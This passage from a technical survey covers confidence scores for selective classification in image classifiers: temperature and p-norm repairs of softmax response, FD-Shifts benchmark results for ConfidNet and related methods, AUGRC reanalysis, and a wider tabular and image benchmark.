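These scores differ in which logits they use. The logit margin uses only the top two. Suppose one input has a single rival class whose logit is 1 below the top, with all others far lower, and a second input has four such rivals. Both have a logit margin of 1, but their softmax responses are 0.73 and 0.40. If the probabilities are accurate, softmax response correctly assigns lower confidence to the second input. The margin may be safer when the network's probabilities for unlikely classes are unreliable, because it ignores those classes.

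### How temperature changes the order

Temperature scaling can reorder inputs because it changes how much each rival class counts. Let $d_j$ be the distance of class $j$'s logit below the top one. Softmax response at temperature $T$ is then

$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j} e^{-d_j/T}},$$

where the sum runs over every class except the predicted one.

Changing the softmax temperature $T$ can reverse which of two inputs gets the higher confidence. For example, in a classifier with ten classes, input A has one logit of 2 and nine of 0, and input B has logits of 2 and 1.5, and eight of −5. At $T = 1$, B has the higher top probability, 0.62 against 0.45, because the softmax terms for A's nine zero logits add up to more than the term for B's 1.5. At $T = 0.25$, A has the higher top probability, 0.997 against 0.88. Relative to the top logit's term, lowering the temperature shrinks the terms for much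 lower logits far faster than those for logits close to the top.

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, softmax response ranks inputs by the logit margin, the gap between the two largest logits. At very high temperatures, it ranks them by the average gap between the largest logit and the others, which ODIN relies on to detect unfamiliar images. Cattelan and Silva found that the best temperature for abstention was generally between 0 and 1, whereas ODIN uses 1,000.

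With two classes there is only one gap. A larger gap gives a higher score at every temperature, so no reordering is possible.

### Dividing by the norm

The repair that worked best on average drops the softmax altogether. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ from the logits, divides them by their $p$-norm, and takes the largest result as the score:

$$g_p = \frac{\max_k z_k - \mu}{\left(\sum_{k} |z_k - \mu|^p\right)^{1/p}}.$$

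The constant $p$ plays much the same role as $1/T$. Raising it gives the largest logits more weight. At $p = 5$, input A scores 0.99997 and input B scores 0.91, so the ranking agrees with the low-temperature one. (Cattelan and Silva also tried the normalised logits inside a softmax with a temperature of its own, which requires tuning two constants.)

Subtracting the mean lets us compute the score from probabilities alone, which is all that some services return. The logarithms of the probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant, and subtracting the mean removes it.

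Normalisation also discards the scale of the logits. Logits of 4, 1 and −5 get the same score as logits of 8, 2 and −10, although the softmax responses are 0.952 and 0.998. With two classes, the centred logits are always equal and opposite, so $g_p$ equals $2^{-1/p}$ for every input and cannot rank them. A binary classifier should therefore keep softmax response or the logit margin.

### Tuning and results on 84 classifiers

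Cattelan and Silva split ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into 5,000 for tuning and 45,000 for testing, and repeated this with ten random splits. The tuning is a plain search:

1. Save the classifier's logits for the labelled tuning images.
2. Compute the score for each candidate constant: whole numbers from 0 to 10 for $p$, or steps of 0.01 from 0.01 to 3 for $T$.
3. Keep the constant with the lowest AURC.
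4. If the result is no better than softmax response, go back to softmax response.

To compare classifiers of different accuracy, they normalise AURC:

$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*}{R - \text{AURC}^*},$$

where $R$ is the full-coverage error rate and $\text{AURC}^*$ is the AURC of a perfect ordering. A perfect score gets 0 and a random one gets 1. The table shows normalised AURC for two classifiers, and then the average reduction over all 84, counting any reduction below 0.01 as zero.

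| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.440 | 0.184 | – |
| Same, temperature tuned for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 | 0.037 |
| Same, temperature tuned for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 | 0.058 |
| Softmax margin | 0.382 | 0.190 | 0.020 |
| Negative entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 | 0 |
| Negative Gini index | 0.449 | 0.186 | 0 |
| Maximum logit | 0.768 | 0.338 | 0 |
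| Maximum logit, $p$-norm | 0.169 | 0.202 | 0.069 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 | 0.055 |

On EfficientNet-V2-XL, $p$-norm normalisation lowered normalised AURC by 62%, the largest improvement in the study, and raised failure AUROC from 77.3% to 87.4%. On VGG16, an older and less accurate network, no alternative beat softmax response, and both the logit margin and the normalised maximum logit did worse. Of the 84 classifiers, 58 improved noticeably.

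The plain logit margin achieved four fifths of the best average gain without any constants. However, the averages count a score's failures as zero gain, on the assumption that the user will notice them and go back to softmax response. A user with no labelled data can't detect these failures, and would make VGG16 worse by switching to the margin.

The check needs little data. The normalised maximum logit nearly reached its best performance with fewer than 500 tuning images on ImageNet, or one for every two classes, and with fewer than 100 on CIFAR-100. With 500 images its average gain was 0.067, while the gain from tuning the temperature fell from 0.058 to 0.052. Fixing $p$ at 5 for every classifier gave a gain of 0.068, so the labels mainly help to decide whether to switch scores at all. More elaborate formulas did not help; a temperature that varies with each input's entropy, which has two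 constants, gained 0.063.

Before tuning, some classifiers were more accurate than others but worse at abstaining. After tuning, ranking the 84 classifiers by accuracy gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by AURC. Among the networks trained with the SYNC loss, better accuracy went with a worse softmax response, but the same tuning might change that.

These gains are hard to reconcile with Rabanser and Papernot's conclusion that the condition for two inputs to swap places as temperature changes holds for only a "vanishingly small subset" of inputs. They reason that the two scores must be exactly equal at some temperature, but that equality marks only the point where the order changes. Inputs A and B tie only at $T \approx 0.68$, yet their order is reversed at every temperature below that. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 can therefore reorder a great many pairs.

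Their experiments are less of a conflict. They found almost no benefit from temperature scaling on CIFAR-100, but they used it for calibration, and the table shows that a temperature chosen for that purpose can miss most of the gain. Their networks, like VGG16, may also have had confidence that needed little repair.

### Too little confidence

Cattelan and Silva initially hypothesised that overconfidence was the cause. During training, a network can lower its loss on images it already classifies correctly by making all its logits larger. They expected normalisation to help by undoing this.

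However, networks that gave many images a softmax response above 0.999 already tended to rank their errors well before tuning. The networks that gained most from tuning were underconfident beforehand, and their scores clustered near the top of the range afterward. Cattelan and Silva suspect that label smoothing and mixup are responsible, which Zhu, Cheng and colleagues had already found to harm the ranking, but they did not test this by training networks with and without them.

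The unlikely classes seem to cause the problem. For EfficientNet-B3, a smaller relative of the problem network, Cattelan and Silva found that the softmax terms of all classes ranked 100th or lower added up to twice the term for the second-ranked class. Softmax response therefore depended more on these roughly 900 classes than on the closest alternative. Tuning the temperature cut their sum to 0.005 times the second class's term, and $p$-norm normalisation cut it to 0.024 times.

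This also explains why the successful repairs, which all reduce the influence of the smallest logits, help the same classifiers. The normalised maximum logit does so more selectively, because centring puts the logits of most unlikely classes near zero, where they add little to the norm, while classes with fairly high logits still contribute.

Tuning the temperature to improve the ranking left the classifiers poorly calibrated. Averaged over the classifiers, expected calibration error was 13.1% for softmax response, 3.0% with the temperature tuned for calibration, and 10.4% with the temperature tuned for AURC. A system that both abstains and reports probabilities may need a separate temperature for each task.

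Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, object to softmax scores in general because they depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all logits by a positive constant changes no prediction, yet it changes the risk-coverage curve, and they argue that no scale is the right one. They prefer the logit margin, which ranks inputs the same way at every scale.

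An example from Liang, Peng and Sun shows that a right scale for the logits can exist. It has four classes of points scattered around the corners of a square, with variance 0.15 in each direction, and a linear classifier whose decisions are already optimal. Dividing the classifier's logits by 0.15 turns the softmax outputs into the true class probabilities, and by Chow's rule softmax response is then the best possible score. Dividing by 0.15 is the same as multiplying by about 6.7, but Liang, Peng and Sun multiply the logits by at most 4. For a real network nobody can derive the scale this way, so the practical options are to tune it on labelled data or use a score that doesn't depend on it.

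### Corrupted images

Calibration often gets worse when the data changes, so constants tuned on clean images might fail on corrupted ones. Cattelan and Silva tested this by tuning the constants on ImageNet and applying them to two other test sets. ImageNetV2 is a new set of images collected by the same procedure as ImageNet, and ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, simulated weather and other corruptions at five levels of severity. The gains on ImageNetV2 were close to those on ImageNet.

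For a ResNet-50, they asked how much coverage the system must give up to restore its original accuracy of 80.8%:

| Test images | Accuracy at full coverage | Softmax response | Tuned temperature | Maximum logit, $p$-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 69.8% | 76.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| ImageNet-C, level 2 | 58.9% | 52.3% | 55.9% | 58.6% |

The last three columns give coverage, so higher is better. On the corrupted images, the normalised score lets the system answer on about six more images per hundred at the same accuracy.

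These figures assume a threshold chosen for the corrupted images. On clean images, the network meets the 80.8% target without abstaining, so a system that kept its clean-data threshold would also answer every corrupted image and be right on only 58.9% of them. The repaired ranking still works after the shift, but the threshold has to be reset using labels from the new conditions or a cautious guess.

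Every classifier's normalised AURC also got worse on ImageNetV2, by about as much as expected from its drop in accuracy. Less accurate classifiers also had worse normalised AURC on ordinary ImageNet, so Cattelan and Silva see no separate failure of the confidence score under distribution shift.

### Adding a second score for unknown classes

Photographs of things outside the class list are harder to handle because the logits describe only the known classes. Scores designed to detect such images can make abstention worse. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. On a ResNet-50, it separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than softmax response did. But it was worse for abstention, because it gave misclassified familiar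 images scores closer to those of correctly classified ones and made unfamiliar images no easier to tell from correct predictions.

Their alternative, SIRC, keeps softmax response and adds a second score that matters only when it is unusually low:

$$C = -(1 - S_1)\left(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\right).$$

Here $S_1$ is softmax response and $S_2$ is a measure of the features that is not tied to any class, such as the sum of their absolute values. Xia and Bouganis set $a$ to three standard deviations below the mean of $S_2$ on familiar images, and $b$ to one divided by that standard deviation.

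For an image with average features, the second bracket is 1.05, so $C$ ranks it almost as softmax response would. For an image six standard deviations below the mean, the bracket is 21. If that image has a softmax response of 0.95, its $C$ is −1.05, which is lower than any image with average features can get, so the system rejects it before any of those. Setting $a$ and $b$ requires only unlabeled familiar images.

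Xia and Bouganis report that SIRC matched or beat softmax response across many sets of unfamiliar images and several convolutional networks. SIRC did less well when Liang, Peng and Sun applied it to EVA, a vision transformer with 88.8% accuracy on ImageNet. Each cell in the table below gives the average selective risk over all coverages, then over coverages up to 10%.

| Test images | Softmax response | SIRC | Logit margin |
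|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.4% / 3.2% | 3.4% / 2.2% | 2.4% / 0.2% |
| Ordinary and corrupted | 5.9% / 4.5% | 5.8% / 3.7% | 4.8% / 0.2% |
| Ordinary and unknown classes | 12.6% / 13.1% | 13.7% / 15.8% | 11.7% / 1.0% |

With softmax response, EVA's error rate on the tenth of ordinary images it was most confident about was about the same as its average error rate across all coverages. This resembles the fault in EfficientNet-V2-XL, and using the margin instead removed most of it. SIRC builds on softmax response, so it had the same fault. The normalised maximum logit might be a better starting point, since it also has the upper limit of 1 that SIRC's formula requires.

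On iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera photographs, and on Amazon product reviews, the margin only roughly matched softmax response, with or without shifted data. At coverages up to 10% on the mixed iWildCam images, its risk was 1.8%, against 1.4% for softmax response. Liang, Peng and Sun also left the temperature of softmax response at 1, so the EVA results reflect the weakness of an untuned softmax more than any special resistance to shift in the margin.

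*Know When to Abstain* (2025) raises another limitation of combined scores like SIRC. Researchers usually design them for unknown classes, so the scores need adapting for changes such as blur, where the image looks different but still belongs to a class seen in training.

### When confidence rounds to one

Rounding causes a different problem for very confident networks. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger and colleagues noticed that softmax response got much worse when they stored logits at 16-bit precision to save disk space. Going back to the standard 32 bits did not fully solve the problem, because the softmax still rounded many probabilities to exactly 1, and inputs tied at 1 cannot be ranked against each other.

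The table shows their results for softmax response on CIFAR-10, using a vision transformer with 98.8% accuracy and a smaller convolutional network with 94.4%.

| Precision | Transformer, share rounded to 1 | Transformer, failure AUROC | Convolutional network, failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92.2% | 69.3% | 92.0% |
| 32-bit | 81.8% | 85.9% | 93.7% |
| 64-bit | 1.9% | 94.9% | 93.7% |

At 32 bits, the default precision, the transformer appears to be worse than the convolutional network at detecting its own errors, but at 64 bits it is better. Any learned predictor tested against the transformer's softmax response at 32 bits would therefore have been compared with a baseline weakened by low precision.

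The size of the effect depends on numerical precision. Near 1, a 32-bit number can't represent differences much smaller than one part in ten million, so the softmax response rounds to 1 if the top logit leads all others by more than about 17. That threshold is about 8 for 16-bit numbers and about 37 for 64-bit numbers.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits before the softmax, or applying temperature scaling first. Temperature scaling helps only at temperatures above 1. Temperatures below 1 usually work better for abstention, but they make the rounding worse. At $T = 0.2$, for example, a logit lead of 3.5 becomes 17.5. A safer approach is to skip the final division and rank inputs by $-\log \sum_j e^{-d_j/T}$, where $d_j$ is the predicted class's logit lead over class $j$ and the sum is over the other classes. This gives the same order as softmax response and doesn't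 round to a common value. The logit margin and the normalised maximum logit don't use the softmax, so this rounding doesn't affect them.

### What the repairs cost

Computing any of these scores for 1,000 classes takes a few thousand arithmetic operations per image, which is negligible next to running the network. Tuning takes seconds or minutes on saved logits. SIRC also needs the last hidden layer's features, which the network has already computed.

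The main requirement is a few hundred labelled images beyond those needed to certify a target risk. The same images can be used for both repair and certification only if the guarantee accounts for every constant tried, as Gogulapati's guarantee does for each combination of score and threshold.

Because this repair takes so little work, the repaired confidence is a fairer baseline for learned failure predictors than raw softmax response. Cattelan and Silva found that the normalised maximum logit improved on softmax response for a VGG19 on CIFAR-100, so tuning the confidence score might have removed some or all of ConfidNet's small lead on that dataset. Liang, Peng and Sun compared scores on a fixed SelectiveNet and found that the logit margin performed about as well as the selection head on CIFAR-10 and better on ImageNet.

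### Inputs with identical logits

Any function of the logits gives the same score to two inputs with identical logits. These scores therefore cannot detect a flaw such as overconfidence on night photographs unless the logits contain some sign of it. Tuning $T$ or $p$ changes how the score is computed from the logits but adds no information to them.

Rabanser and Papernot divide a classifier's distance from perfect ordering into five sources: ambiguous inputs, a model too limited for the task, poor ranking, small samples, and a remainder that covers imperfect training and distribution shift. Replacing the confidence score changes neither the classifier nor the data, so it mainly addresses poor ranking. A score computed from the logits can correct only the part of the ranking error that is detectable from them.

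They also tested whether the classifier's features contain information about its errors that its confidence misses. They trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images and used the other 20% to train a small network that predicts the classifier's errors from the classifier's last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, the small network learned little beyond the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars, its estimates of correctness became clearly better than the classifier's as training went on, and temperature scaling did not remove that advantage. With an ensemble of five networks, the advantage stayed close to zero. The experiment measures the squared error of the estimates, which also falls when calibration improves, so it doesn't show how many mistakes a system would avoid by using the small network to decide when to abstain.

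## A common benchmark across kinds of failure: FD-Shifts

Extra information about errors is useful only if it leaves fewer mistakes among the predictions a system accepts. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) compared learned and post-hoc confidence scores on that basis, using six image datasets and several kinds of distribution shift. Jaeger and colleagues named the benchmark FD-Shifts and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023. They concluded that no method from the literature beats softmax response across a realistic range of failures. The learned modules did win some of the tests, though, and ConfidNet's results look better once one checks which classifier each score ran on.

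### Four fields, four tests

Four research fields had been working on the same problem with different tests. Work on misclassification detection, such as ConfidNet, measured how well a score ranks errors below correct predictions on ordinary test data. Work on out-of-distribution detection, such as DeVries and Taylor's branch, measured how well a score separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Under that test, accepting a familiar image counts as correct even if the classifier gets it wrong. Papers on selective classification reported selective risk at a few coverages, almost always without distribution shift. Work on uncertainty quantification used measures such as the negative log-likelihood, which mix ranking with calibration and apply only to class probabilities.

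As a result, nobody had compared ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and the DeVries and Taylor branch with one another, although all three train an output to signal likely errors.

Jaeger and colleagues also point out that a method which changes the classifier changes which predictions count as errors, so it is evaluated on a different test set. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right, and its confidence score has a failure AUROC of 0.80. A second method makes the classifier misclassify ten more images, gives those ten the lowest confidence scores, and leaves the rest of the order unchanged. The AUROC for separating the old errors from the correct predictions is still about 0.80, and for the new errors it is 1, so the overall AUROC rises to about 0.90. Yet at every coverage, the second system accepts at least as many errors as the first.

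Jaeger and colleagues therefore used AURC, which also reflects how many errors the classifier makes. They had to write their own code to compute it. In one existing program, the risk fell to zero below the smallest coverage a score could reach, which favored scores that give many inputs the same top value. Another treated tied inputs as if they had an order, which added noise.

### Six datasets and four kinds of test

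Besides CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the benchmark has three datasets closer to real use. iWildCam contains wildlife photographs, CAMELYON contains tissue patches that a network labels as tumor or normal, and BREEDS sorts ImageNet photographs into 13 broad categories.

Jaeger and colleagues tested four situations:

- Ordinary test images come from the same source as the training data.
- Corrupted images have one of 15 kinds of damage, such as noise or blur, at five strengths.
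- New subclasses belong to a known class but look different, such as an unseen breed of dog or tissue from another hospital.
- New classes are ones the classifier never learned, taken from another dataset or held out of training.

In the test with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues removed misclassified familiar images so that rejecting them would neither improve nor worsen a confidence score's result. AURC is high in this test even when the confidence score ranks the images perfectly, because every unfamiliar image counts as an error and such images can make up most of the test set. When a CIFAR-100 classifier is also tested on SVHN digits, about 79% of the images are unfamiliar. A perfect ranking would then have an AURC of about 0.47, and softmax response has 0.53.

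All scores on a dataset used the same architecture: a small convolutional network for SVHN, VGG-13 for the CIFAR datasets, and ResNet-50 for the rest. Jaeger and colleagues averaged most results over five training runs, but used ten on CAMELYON, where results varied a lot, and two on BREEDS. They computed softmax response at 64-bit precision, which avoids the rounding failure described earlier.

### Results

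The table gives AURC times 1,000, and lower is better. In the dropout column, the confidence score is the highest class probability after averaging 50 passes through the network.

| Test | Softmax response | ConfidNet | DeVries and Taylor | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary images** | | | | |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.32 | 5.22 | 5.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 67.0 |
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 143 | 95.8 | 52.6 |
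| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 5.04 | 33.8 | 6.93 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.81 | 7.27 | 4.75 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 | 8.30 | 9.71 | 7.79 |
| **Corrupted images** | | | | |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0 | 88.8 | 97.5 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 289 | 290 | 327 | 269 |
| **New subclasses** | | | | |
| iWildCam | 69.5 | 144 | 100 | 65.9 |
| CAMELYON | 143 | 132 | 282 | 151 |
| CIFAR-100, in broad groups | 230 | 232 | 241 | 217 |
| **New classes** | | | | |
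| CIFAR-10, new images from CIFAR-100 | 226 | 224 | 226 | 226 |
| CIFAR-100, new images from CIFAR-10 | 312 | 321 | 332 | 311 |
| CIFAR-100, new images from TinyImageNet | 321 | 285 | 338 | 318 |

The branch had the lowest AURC of all 12 scores on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-100 it did worse than softmax response in both accuracy (72.6% against 75.1%) and failure AUROC (84.2% against 87.4%). It beat softmax response in four of the benchmark's 23 tests, some of which are not shown here, and tied in one.

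ConfidNet beat softmax response in ten of the 23 tests and tied in one. Several of its wins were tiny, such as an AURC of 427 against 429, while its AURC on iWildCam was more than twice that of softmax response. The conclusion that nothing beats softmax response therefore means that no method does so consistently across tests. It also relies partly on dropout, which Jaeger and colleagues count among the softmax baselines because it needs no extra module. Dropout beat plain softmax response on all six ordinary test sets, and ConfidNet beat dropout on only one of them. But dropout took 50 passes per image, whereas ConfidNet needs about as much computation as two passes.

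The results for Deep Gamblers fit what Feng and colleagues found about discarding learned selectors. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, the method's own abstention output had an AURC of 89.8, while softmax response on networks trained with the same loss, averaged over dropout passes, had 66.3, the lowest of any score on that dataset.

### Where the learned modules won

ConfidNet's clearest success was on CAMELYON, where it halved the AURC of softmax response. Both scores came from classifiers with 94.0% accuracy, so the gain was due to better ranking. ConfidNet's failure AUROC was 95.6%, against 89.2% for softmax response. Because CAMELYON has only two classes, changing the temperature cannot reorder the inputs. Softmax response, entropy and the maximum logit all had an AURC of 10.1. ConfidNet's score must have reflected signs of error in the images that these scores did not.

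ConfidNet's advantage over softmax response shrank on tissue from a new hospital, where its AURC was 132 against 143. Deep Gamblers' abstention output beat ConfidNet on the ordinary CAMELYON images, with an AURC of 4.08, but did much worse than softmax response at the new hospital, with an AURC of 218. A better classifier helped more than a better score. A pretrained vision transformer with softmax response had an AURC of 1 or less on the ordinary images and 62.5 at the new hospital.

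For images from new classes, a simple post-hoc score did about as well as the best learned module. ConfidNet's largest gain in this group came on CIFAR-100 with TinyImageNet, where it reduced AURC from 321 to 285, but the maximum logit did better, at 270. With SVHN digits as the new images, the branch had the best result on CIFAR-10, at 420, while the maximum logit had 421 with no extra training.

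A threshold can fail when the data shift, even if the confidence score ranks predictions well. Jaeger and colleagues used Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 algorithm to set thresholds on ConfidNet's score for CIFAR-100, aiming for an error rate of at most 15%. The thresholds met this limit on ordinary test images, but the error rate exceeded it as the images became more corrupted. Thresholds set with a smaller permitted chance of failure exceeded the limit only at more severe levels of corruption.

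### The ConfidNet reversal

On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet ranks errors better than dropout does but has a worse AURC.

| Score | Failure AUROC | Accuracy | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidNet | 88.9% | 73.3% | 72.7 |
| Dropout | 87.5% | 75.5% | 67.0 |

Of the 12 scores, ConfidNet ranks first by failure AUROC and sixth by AURC. The rankings differ because some of the other scores average over dropout passes, which changes the predictions as well as the confidence. Averaging prevents about 200 errors on the 9,000 test images, which improves AURC. ConfidNet's predictions still include those errors, and they may be easy to detect, which would raise its failure AUROC.

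The AUGRC formula from the first section gives a rough estimate of both effects, because one of its terms depends on ranking and the other only on accuracy. Multiplied by 1,000, the ranking term is 21.7 for ConfidNet and 23.1 for dropout, so ConfidNet is 1.4 better. The accuracy term is 35.6 for ConfidNet and 30.0 for dropout, so ConfidNet is 5.6 worse. With its accuracy unchanged, ConfidNet would need a failure AUROC of about 91.1% to match dropout's AUGRC.

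However, most of the accuracy gap comes from the classifier that ConfidNet monitored. Jaeger and colleagues used validation data to decide, separately for each score, whether to train the classifier with dropout. On CIFAR-100, they used dropout for ConfidNet's classifier, which is 73.3% accurate in a single pass, but not for softmax response's, which is 75.1% accurate. Averaging 50 passes through the dropout network raises its accuracy to 75.5%, slightly above the network trained without dropout.

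The main CIFAR-100 scores, 72.7 for ConfidNet and 70.2 for softmax response, therefore come from two different classifiers. In their study of rounding, Jaeger and colleagues also report softmax response for a network with 73.3% accuracy, evidently the one trained with dropout. Its AURC is 77.4, so ConfidNet does better on that network. On iWildCam, matching the classifiers in the same way gives softmax response 69.0, still far better than ConfidNet's 143. On the other four datasets, both scores already used the same type of training. So when both scores are computed for the classifier ConfidNet monitors, ConfidNet beats softmax response on four of the six datasets.

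The best choice therefore depends on whether the classifier can change. If it is fixed, ConfidNet may reduce the number of accepted errors. If it can be retrained, it makes sense to look for a more accurate classifier first, since a small gain in accuracy can outweigh a better ranking. One could also do both by averaging dropout passes to make the predictions and training a module to score them, but FD-Shifts doesn't include that combination.

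### Networks and settings

VGG-13 was already a small and old network in 2022, so the results may not carry over to larger models. Jaeger and colleagues also tested a pretrained vision transformer, but only with scores that don't use a learned failure predictor, so it is unknown from these results whether ConfidNet or the branch would help a transformer. The choice of classifier did make a large difference. With softmax response, the transformer reduced AURC on CIFAR-100 from 70.2 to 14.2, mostly because it was more accurate, but it did worse than the ResNet-50 on iWildCam, at 86.1 against 62.3.

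To check that they had implemented the methods well, Jaeger and colleagues compared their versions with the original configurations. Their Deep Gamblers network had a selective risk of 1.37% at 90% coverage on CIFAR-10, against 2.19% in the original paper. Their version of the branch detected unfamiliar images better than one trained on the original schedule in every setting except one, where its AUROC was 96.5% instead of 97.0%. For ConfidNet, they kept the last training epoch because selecting the best one on their small validation set of 1,000 images gave worse results.

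Poor settings are harder to rule out. Jaeger and colleagues tried up to seven values of Deep Gamblers' payoff, but report no similar search over the branch's budget, which may be too small for CIFAR-100. Too little training could also explain ConfidNet's poor result on iWildCam, where it had eight epochs, compared with 220 on the CIFAR datasets. But it did best on CAMELYON, where it had only four epochs and saw about as many images in total as on iWildCam. The two tasks also differ in their classes, since iWildCam has many species and some are much rarer than others.

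FD-Shifts also doesn't include the normalized maximum logit or softmax response with a temperature tuned for AURC. Either might have been a stronger baseline than plain softmax response on some of these networks.

### Would another metric change the order?

AURC weights the most confident errors heavily, which could have distorted these results. Traub and colleagues derive how much each error contributes. Among 100 predictions ranked from most to least confident, an error at rank 1 adds about seven times as much to AURC as an error at rank 50, but only about twice as much to AUGRC.

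As on CIFAR-10, some very confident errors in BREEDS come from problems with the labels. For example, Jaeger and colleagues found a photograph of a bird in front of a monitor, where both objects belong to classes in the dataset. High confidence on this image is not necessarily a bad mistake.

AUGRC also equals half the probability that, of two predictions drawn at random, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. It therefore improves when either accuracy or failure AUROC improves and the other stays the same. In the earlier example, where a method adds ten easily detected errors, failure AUROC improves from 0.80 to 0.90 but AUGRC gets worse, rising from 0.023 to 0.036.

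Traub and colleagues recomputed the benchmark with AUGRC. The table gives their results for ordinary test images, again multiplied by 1,000.

| Dataset | Softmax response | ConfidNet | DeVries and Taylor | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.93 | 4.70 | 4.57 | 4.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.6 | 57.5 | 69.6 | 53.1 |
| iWildCam | 48.0 | 82.0 | 61.7 | 42.8 |
| CAMELYON | 8.13 | 4.36 | 24.3 | 5.64 |
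| SVHN | 3.44 | 3.43 | 5.56 | 3.40 |
| BREEDS | 6.86 | 6.89 | 8.24 | 6.89 |

Softmax response, ConfidNet and the branch keep the same order on all six datasets. The ConfidNet reversal also remains, since dropout still does better on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. So changing the metric doesn't overturn the learned modules' poor results, although ConfidNet does move up among the 13 scores, from ninth to sixth on CIFAR-10 and from tenth to seventh on BREEDS.

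Some results under shift change more between AURC and AUGRC. On CIFAR-100 with new images from TinyImageNet, ConfidNet's AURC is 11% below that of softmax response, but its AUGRC is only about 1.5% lower (200 against 203). Much of its apparent advantage in AURC came from the most confident part of the ranking. On new subclasses of CIFAR-100, the branch is clearly behind softmax response in AURC but level with it in AUGRC.

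Traub and colleagues checked how stable these rankings are by resampling each test set 500 times. This accounts for chance in which test images were chosen, but a new training run could still change the order of nearly equal scores. The difference between 3.43 and 3.44 on SVHN is far too small to matter in practice.

### The 2025 update

In November 2025, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier repeated much of the comparison with newer post-hoc scores. They trained VGG-13 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. Some networks had a ConfidNet head, some used DeVries and Taylor's loss, and some used the Deep Gamblers loss. Within each group, they compared the learned confidence output with 21 other scores, using AURC and AUGRC. Comparing within groups removes the mismatch in training that weakened the 2018 comparison.

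Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier looked for groups of scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best one. For ordinary errors, these groups mostly contained softmax response, the learned confidence outputs, and GEN, a relative of entropy. The learned outputs therefore did better than in the 2022 benchmark, where the learned confidence branch did worse than softmax response on most datasets. But they only tied with softmax response, which is preferable in a tie because it needs no extra training. The researchers also tuned a temperature for the scores computed from logits, which made the baseline stronger than before.

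Post-hoc scores led on images from new classes. The energy score and the maximum logit did best when these images resembled the training data. For less similar images, the best scores often measured the angle between an image's features and the classifier's weights for each class, or the distance to the nearest decision boundary. This also held for networks trained with DeVries and Taylor's loss, even though DeVries and Taylor designed it to detect images from new classes.

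Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also fine-tuned a vision transformer. For ordinary errors, they again name GEN and softmax response, not the learned outputs, as the leading scores. For new classes, the best scores mostly measured how poorly a new image's features could be reconstructed from a summary of the training features. The study doesn't cover corrupted images or how much computation the methods need, so it updates only part of the 2022 results.

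Since no post-hoc score was best for every network, they also tried to predict which ones would suit a given classifier. Their method measures how tightly the training images of each class cluster in the last hidden layer, and how well those clusters line up with the classifier's weights. It then suggests a shortlist of about eight of the 22 scores, without using any unfamiliar images. They fitted it on VGG-13 networks and tested it on ResNet-18 networks. The best score on the shortlist came closer to the best of all 22 than any single fixed score did, reducing the average gap by 55% to 80%, but getting the full benefit requires knowing which score on the shortlist is best. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned vision transformers, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

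## Wider tests: tabular data, medical images and adversarial inputs

FD-Shifts covers six image datasets, and the ranking of the scores it compares changed from one dataset to the next. In 2024, Pugnana and colleagues tested 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets, where each example is a row of values such as a loan applicant's income and debts.

Their benchmark includes six kinds of learned score, four from ConfidNet, SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training, and two, REG and SELE, from Franc and colleagues. REG trains a second model to predict the classifier's loss on each input, and SELE trains one to rank inputs by minimizing a smooth stand-in for AURC. Both train the classifier on half of the training data and the second model on the other half.

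The post-hoc methods include plain softmax response and ensembles of ten networks. They also include networks trained with the SelectiveNet or Self-Adaptive Training losses but with their predictions ranked by softmax response, as Feng and colleagues recommend.

### Eighteen methods, five criteria

Pugnana and colleagues asked five things of each method:

- How many errors remain at target coverages from 70% to 99%?
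- How often does coverage fall short of the target?
- Do the rejections fall evenly on all classes?
- Can the method meet a target error rate instead of a target coverage?
- Does it reject images of random noise?

To compare tasks of different difficulty, they divided each method's selective risk by the error rate of always guessing the most common class. The table gives this relative error for the two best and two worst methods, separately for two-class tasks and tasks with more classes. A dash means the method was not among the two best or two worst for that type of task.

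| Method | Two classes, 99% coverage | Two classes, 70% coverage | More classes, 99% coverage | More classes, 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, averaged softmax response | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| Softmax response | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Deep Gamblers | 0.615 | 0.564 | – | – |
| REG | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| SELE | – | – | 0.252 | 0.217 |

The worst methods are already behind at 99% coverage, where they reject almost nothing, so part of the gap comes from weaker classifiers. This is expected for REG and SELE, whose classifiers saw only half the training data. But their scores are also poor at selecting which inputs to reject. On tasks with more than two classes, lowering coverage from 99% to 70% cuts relative error by 36% for softmax response, 14% for SELE, and not at all for REG.

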